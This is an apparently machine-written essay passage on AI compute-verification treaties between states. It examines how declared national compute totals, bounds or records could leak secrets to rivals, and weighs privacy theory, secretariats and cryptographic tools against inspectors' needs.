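A simplified version of the proof shows why almost any useful figure carries this risk. Suppose a state will declare whether it is below a cap, and its secret is whether it has a hidden military cluster. The rival thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question and that the two answers are independent. Someone who knows both answers tells the rival only that they are the same. This hint alone leaves the odds of a hidden cluster even. But when the state truthfully declares that it is below the cap, the rival knows that the hidden cluster exists.

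A rival can use the declared figure as a key to decode a hint. Making the figure less exact doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and Naor, who conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", show how to construct hints that work even with an approximate figure.

However, a figure works poorly as a key if the rival can predict it. If the rival was already 95 percent sure that the state was below the cap, the hint alone would make it 95 percent sure of the hidden cluster, and the declaration would add only the remaining five percentage points. The full proof requires the release to have at least three bits of unpredictability for every bit in the secret.

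Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and say the result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. A rival would rarely find a hint that fits so well. But an ordinary percentage can be nearly as useful, as the leaked 28 percent share was for the CIA's budget.

The database can reveal information about the woman in the example even if she isn't in it. Similarly, a state can't fully protect its military chips by leaving them out of the total, because a rival might learn how their number compares with the number of civilian chips and use the total to estimate it. A state can't prove that a total is harmless regardless of what its rivals know, so it can only test the total against particular things they might know.

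Dwork and Naor recommend a weaker guarantee called differential privacy. Under it, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the publisher. For a group of c people, the factor can grow to e^(cε). If each chip counts as a person and ε is 0.01, the factor is 1.01 for one chip, 2.7 for 100 chips and about 22,000 for 1,000 chips. The guarantee would therefore hide a single chip very well but give little protection to the clusters of thousands that a state wants to hide.

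### When a figure can leak nothing

A release has perfect privacy if it leaves everyone's beliefs about a secret unchanged. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz, 2019) gives an example with two fair coins. If someone tosses both and announces only whether they match, listeners learn something about the pair but nothing about how either coin landed.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and announces only whether they match. This tells a listener nothing about either coin on its own. A national total is a sum, which usually reveals more. If the announcer gives the number of heads instead, a total of zero or two reveals both coins, and only a total of one leaves each coin equally likely to be heads or tails. Even the announcement about matching reveals the second coin to a listener who has seen the first, much as a rival may have satellite images of one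 data centre.

Rassouli and colleagues also prove that a publisher who wants perfect privacy has to withhold at least as much information as the most revealing item contains. A country with most of its chips at one site would have to withhold nearly everything about its total. Their method protects individual items, but a rival usually cares more about what the country as a whole can do.

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) studies the more general case of a figure that is related to a secret. If part of the figure is unrelated to the secret, the state can safely release that part. If the secret completely determines the figure, disclosing anything about the figure reveals an equal amount of information about the secret. Between these extremes, the state can disclose something about the figure without revealing anything about the secret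 only if some property of the figure has the same average whatever the secret is.

Suppose a rival believes that a country's total depends on how good its best secret model is, with these probabilities:

| Secret model | Small total | Medium total | Large total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A medium total is equally likely whether or not the country has a strong model, so the country can announce whether its total is medium without revealing anything about the model. But a treaty would require it to disclose whether the total is large. A rival that began with even odds would lower its estimate of the chance of a strong model to 38 percent if told the total was not large, and raise it to 71 percent if told it was. The theorem guarantees only that the country can disclose something about its total without revealing anything about the model, and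 that may not be the information the treaty requires.

If the figure is a yes-or-no answer, the condition is stricter because the answer must be statistically independent of the secret. A strong model must be just as likely when the country is above the cap as when it is below. But negotiators propose to limit compute largely because it is evidence of capability. A cap that met the condition would do little to limit capability, so the answer for a sensible cap will always reveal something about the secret.

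Calmon and colleagues also assume that the state discloses information only once and that the rival has no other evidence. Neither would be true under a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft calls for updates at least every 90 days. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to use its own satellites and other "national technical means", so a rival would have plenty of other evidence to combine with a total.

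The unavoidable leak may still be tiny. A yes-or-no answer on compliance reveals at most one bit on average about anything, and at most 0.29 bits if the partner is already 95 percent sure the state is complying. The practical question is how much verification a state loses by keeping the leak small.

### Declaring something familiar or something vague

The safest figure to declare is one that rivals already know. The United States could announce about 15 million H100e without surprising many analysts, just as it publishes intelligence budgets that outsiders had estimated fairly well.

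A total that covers only the sites rivals already know about reveals little to them, but it is also of little use for checking treaty compliance, because inspectors mainly want to find the chips that rivals haven't found. Two of the best-documented Chinese sites, at Horinger and Ulanqab, have about 204,000 H100e between them, only 9 percent of China's total for June 2026. A treaty that required countries to declare only sites like these would leave most of China's chips uncounted.

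The declaration would still have some value, since it would commit the state to a definition and a number that later evidence could prove false. It would also have a small drawback. The state can't be sure what its rival knows, and confirming the rival's estimate would show the rival that its sources were reliable.

A state could instead declare something only loosely tied to capability, such as electric power. By the earlier estimate, this would remove about half as much uncertainty about capability as an exact compute total, but the loss to verification would be much larger. At 480 to 1,400 H100e per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site could have between 48,000 and 140,000 H100e. If inspectors assumed the lower number and the higher one was true, the extra chips could perform 2.75 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, which is 275 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

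Inspectors can learn more from power data if they also know what the chips are supposed to be doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites research showing that power measurements limit hidden computation much more tightly when inspectors can re-run the declared work. But re-running the work requires its code and data, which are far more sensitive than a compute total.

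The paper's method compares the electric current that chips draw with a reference set of declared workloads. It worked when the reference set included every workload, but a missing workload set off almost continuous alarms, and a partly included one could blind the monitor. The paper suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload. A state that offers only a vague national figure may therefore still have to disclose much more detail about the workloads in its data centres.

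### Declaring an upper limit

A state can also declare an upper bound, such as "no more than 5 million H100e". If a rival accepts ChinaTalk's range and trusts the bound, that declaration would reduce the variance in its estimate of China's total by only about 12 percent. A bound of 3 million would reduce it by about 58 percent.

The looser bound is much less useful for the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. If inspectors know only an upper bound on a country's capacity, they have to assume that any capacity unaccounted for, up to that bound, could be doing something forbidden. The table shows how few unexplained chips it would take to exceed various limits in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation.

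| Limit on one training run (FLOP) | Unexplained chips needed to reach it (H100e) | Share of China's June 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 334 | 0.015% |
| 10^25 | 3,340 | 0.15% |
| 10^26 | 33,400 | 1.5% |
| 10^27 | 334,000 | 15% |

Suppose a country has 2.8 million H100e and inspectors have accounted for all the work done on them. If the state declares only that its total is at most 5 million, up to 2.2 million H100e could be unaccounted for, more than six times what a run of 10^27 FLOP needs. If it lowers that bound to 3 million, at most 200,000 could be unaccounted for, which is too few for such a run, so inspectors could rule one out. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require a bound within a few hundred chips of the true total, and the state might as well declare the exact figure. The inspectors' records of the work would also reveal the total unless they kept those records confidential.

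A state that chooses its own bound reveals something about how many chips it has, because a state with far fewer would probably have offered a lower number. Negotiators could avoid this by setting the same bound for every state.

Other ways to coarsen a figure are to add random noise, report it late, or attest only that it is below the limit. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that developers could attest that their training compute is below a limit without revealing how they trained the model.

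### Restricting who sees the figure

Many countries could sign a treaty without all of them seeing each other's totals. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to reassure the rival from which it most wants to hide its total, so restricting access would help only if a third party received the figures instead.

Daley proposes a technical secretariat run by both governments. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a more technical version that could be added quickly to existing data centres. Devices would record network traffic, inspectors would check it by repeating some of the computation, and the system would share the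 results in a controlled way.

Under such a system, each government has to trust the secretariat's conclusions without seeing the evidence. It also has to trust the staff, and the CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why it might not. Secrecy would also prevent anyone outside the secretariat from checking a country's figure, the way anyone can now compare China's published figure with Zakaria's estimate. If politicians who opposed the treaty accused the other side of cheating, the treaty's supporters could not publish the numbers to prove them wrong.

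### Better tools for inspectors and for spies

In his August 2026 article, Daley mainly argues that better analysis won't necessarily make this problem easier. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in compliance data can also use that data to infer things the state never meant to disclose. Patterns of chip outages, for instance, may show how reliable a country's computing is.

Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, making its partner less certain of its compliance. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it also makes the risk of exposure harder to limit. The inspected state then assumes the worst about what inspectors could learn, while its partner asks for more access, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

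He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

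The loop is plausible but not inevitable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the minimum openness that gives assurance and the maximum that is safe. Suppose inspectors need records for 60 percent of a country's chip-hours, and a rival could exploit records for 80 percent. A deal is still possible if better software lowers these thresholds to 40 and 50 percent, but not if it lowers them to 40 and 35 percent, because any records sufficient for inspectors would then also be enough for a rival to exploit. Nobody has measured either threshold for compute.

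Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring should keep the evidence of compliance technically and institutionally separate from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the technical body to test whether information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data.

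Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as evidence that this is partly achievable. He describes it as a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but adds that it doesn't show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. A bounded task has a fixed question and limited data, whereas an intelligence agency can ask its own questions and use evidence the designers never considered. Daley concludes that some leakage is unavoidable, and that no treaty safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

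### Harack's case for private verification

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. One side would run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it had used the right program and data. Both sides can examine a program line by line to make sure it keeps and sends nothing unnecessary, whereas human inspectors remember what they see.

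Some of this already works. In one demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Such demonstrations can use confidential computing, in which a chip shields the data it is processing even from the machine's operator. Nvidia's H100 and its successors support this.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he warns against relying on it to protect state secrets from a great power. MIRI also doubts that today's AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Harack's longer-term solution is a neutral data centre overseen by both sides. A state's chips would produce cryptographic commitments as they ran, which identify data without revealing it. The state could later bring the data to the neutral centre, where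 inspectors would use the commitments to confirm it was genuine and then run their tests in private. Harack expects a more complete system like this to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Harack and Daley are partly worried about different leaks. Harack's tools protect the data that goes into a calculation, but not its result. Dwork and Naor make the same distinction about cryptographic methods for computing a shared result from private data. They write that protecting the inputs is "meaningless" if the result itself gives away the secret. A state that used perfect cryptography to calculate its national total would still reveal that total to its rival.

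The United Nations brief on verification lists the size and speed of a state's computing resources among the claims that verifiers should be able to confirm without exposing proprietary information. It therefore treats a figure like a compute total as information to be verified rather than protected.

Harack's tools could help most if a treaty required states to prove something narrower than their total compute. A state could prove that none of its declared chips had been used in a run above 10^25 FLOP, without revealing its total or the size of its largest run. But this proof would cover only the declared chips. To make sure that there were no others, inspectors would still need an inventory, which would show them the national total.

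Even a sound proof can give false confidence about secrecy. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that hardware can confirm which program ran, but not that the program released only what it should have. The timing of jobs on shared machines can also reveal a research strategy, even when all the data is sealed. This supports Daley's view that leaks will remain, although a few yes-or-no answers would probably leak much less than a full register of chips.

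### Old declarations and new evidence

A rival can store every declaration and analyse it again years later. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* lists computing power and outside information among the resources that determine what an attacker can extract. A rival is likely to gain more of both over time, so Daley advises states to consider what future systems could infer from current data.

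If inspectors had confirmed China's total for the end of 2025, for example, an analyst's standard error for smuggled chips would have fallen from 350,000 to about 155,000 H100e by the earlier calculation. If court records or a defector later revealed exactly how many chips Chinese factories had made, the analyst could subtract domestic production from the old total and reduce the error to about 52,000. Without that total, the production figure would have revealed nothing about smuggling, assuming that errors in the estimates of domestic production and smuggling are unrelated.

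Totals lose some of their value as they age. If China's capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a total from two years ago will be 16 percent of the current one, and rivals will learn little from it about what the country can do now. Old totals pose more risk to secrets that change slowly, such as smuggling routes and developers' habits.

Old totals can also make new ones more revealing, even if the state declares the same kind of figure each time. If a country's developers eventually publish the sizes of their past training runs, a rival could compare these with the totals declared at the time to learn what share of the country's compute usually goes into its largest run. If this reduced the rival's uncertainty about allocation from a standard deviation of 0.33 powers of ten to 0.15, the next exact total would remove 13 percent of the remaining variance in its estimate of the best model,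 up from 8 percent. If the rival also became equally sure about the developers' efficiency, the reduction would be 27 percent.

A government can't fully protect itself by testing a declaration before publishing it. According to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, a privacy audit can disprove a claim of safety by finding an attack that works, but it can't prove the claim, because a stronger attack may always exist. If a team of analysts learns nothing from a proposed total, that is good evidence that the total is safe against current methods and information, but not against later ones. The government would need to repeat the test before each new declaration, giving the analysts everything its rivals had learned since the last one.

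Detailed records pose a greater risk than totals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that monitors a cluster's traffic without letting the verifier extract proprietary data. But the monitored party has to keep the underlying records for as long as the agreement requires, and spies could steal them during that time. Daley would limit how long the technical body keeps information. Shorter retention would reduce the risk of theft but leave inspectors with less to recheck if evidence of cheating emerged years later.
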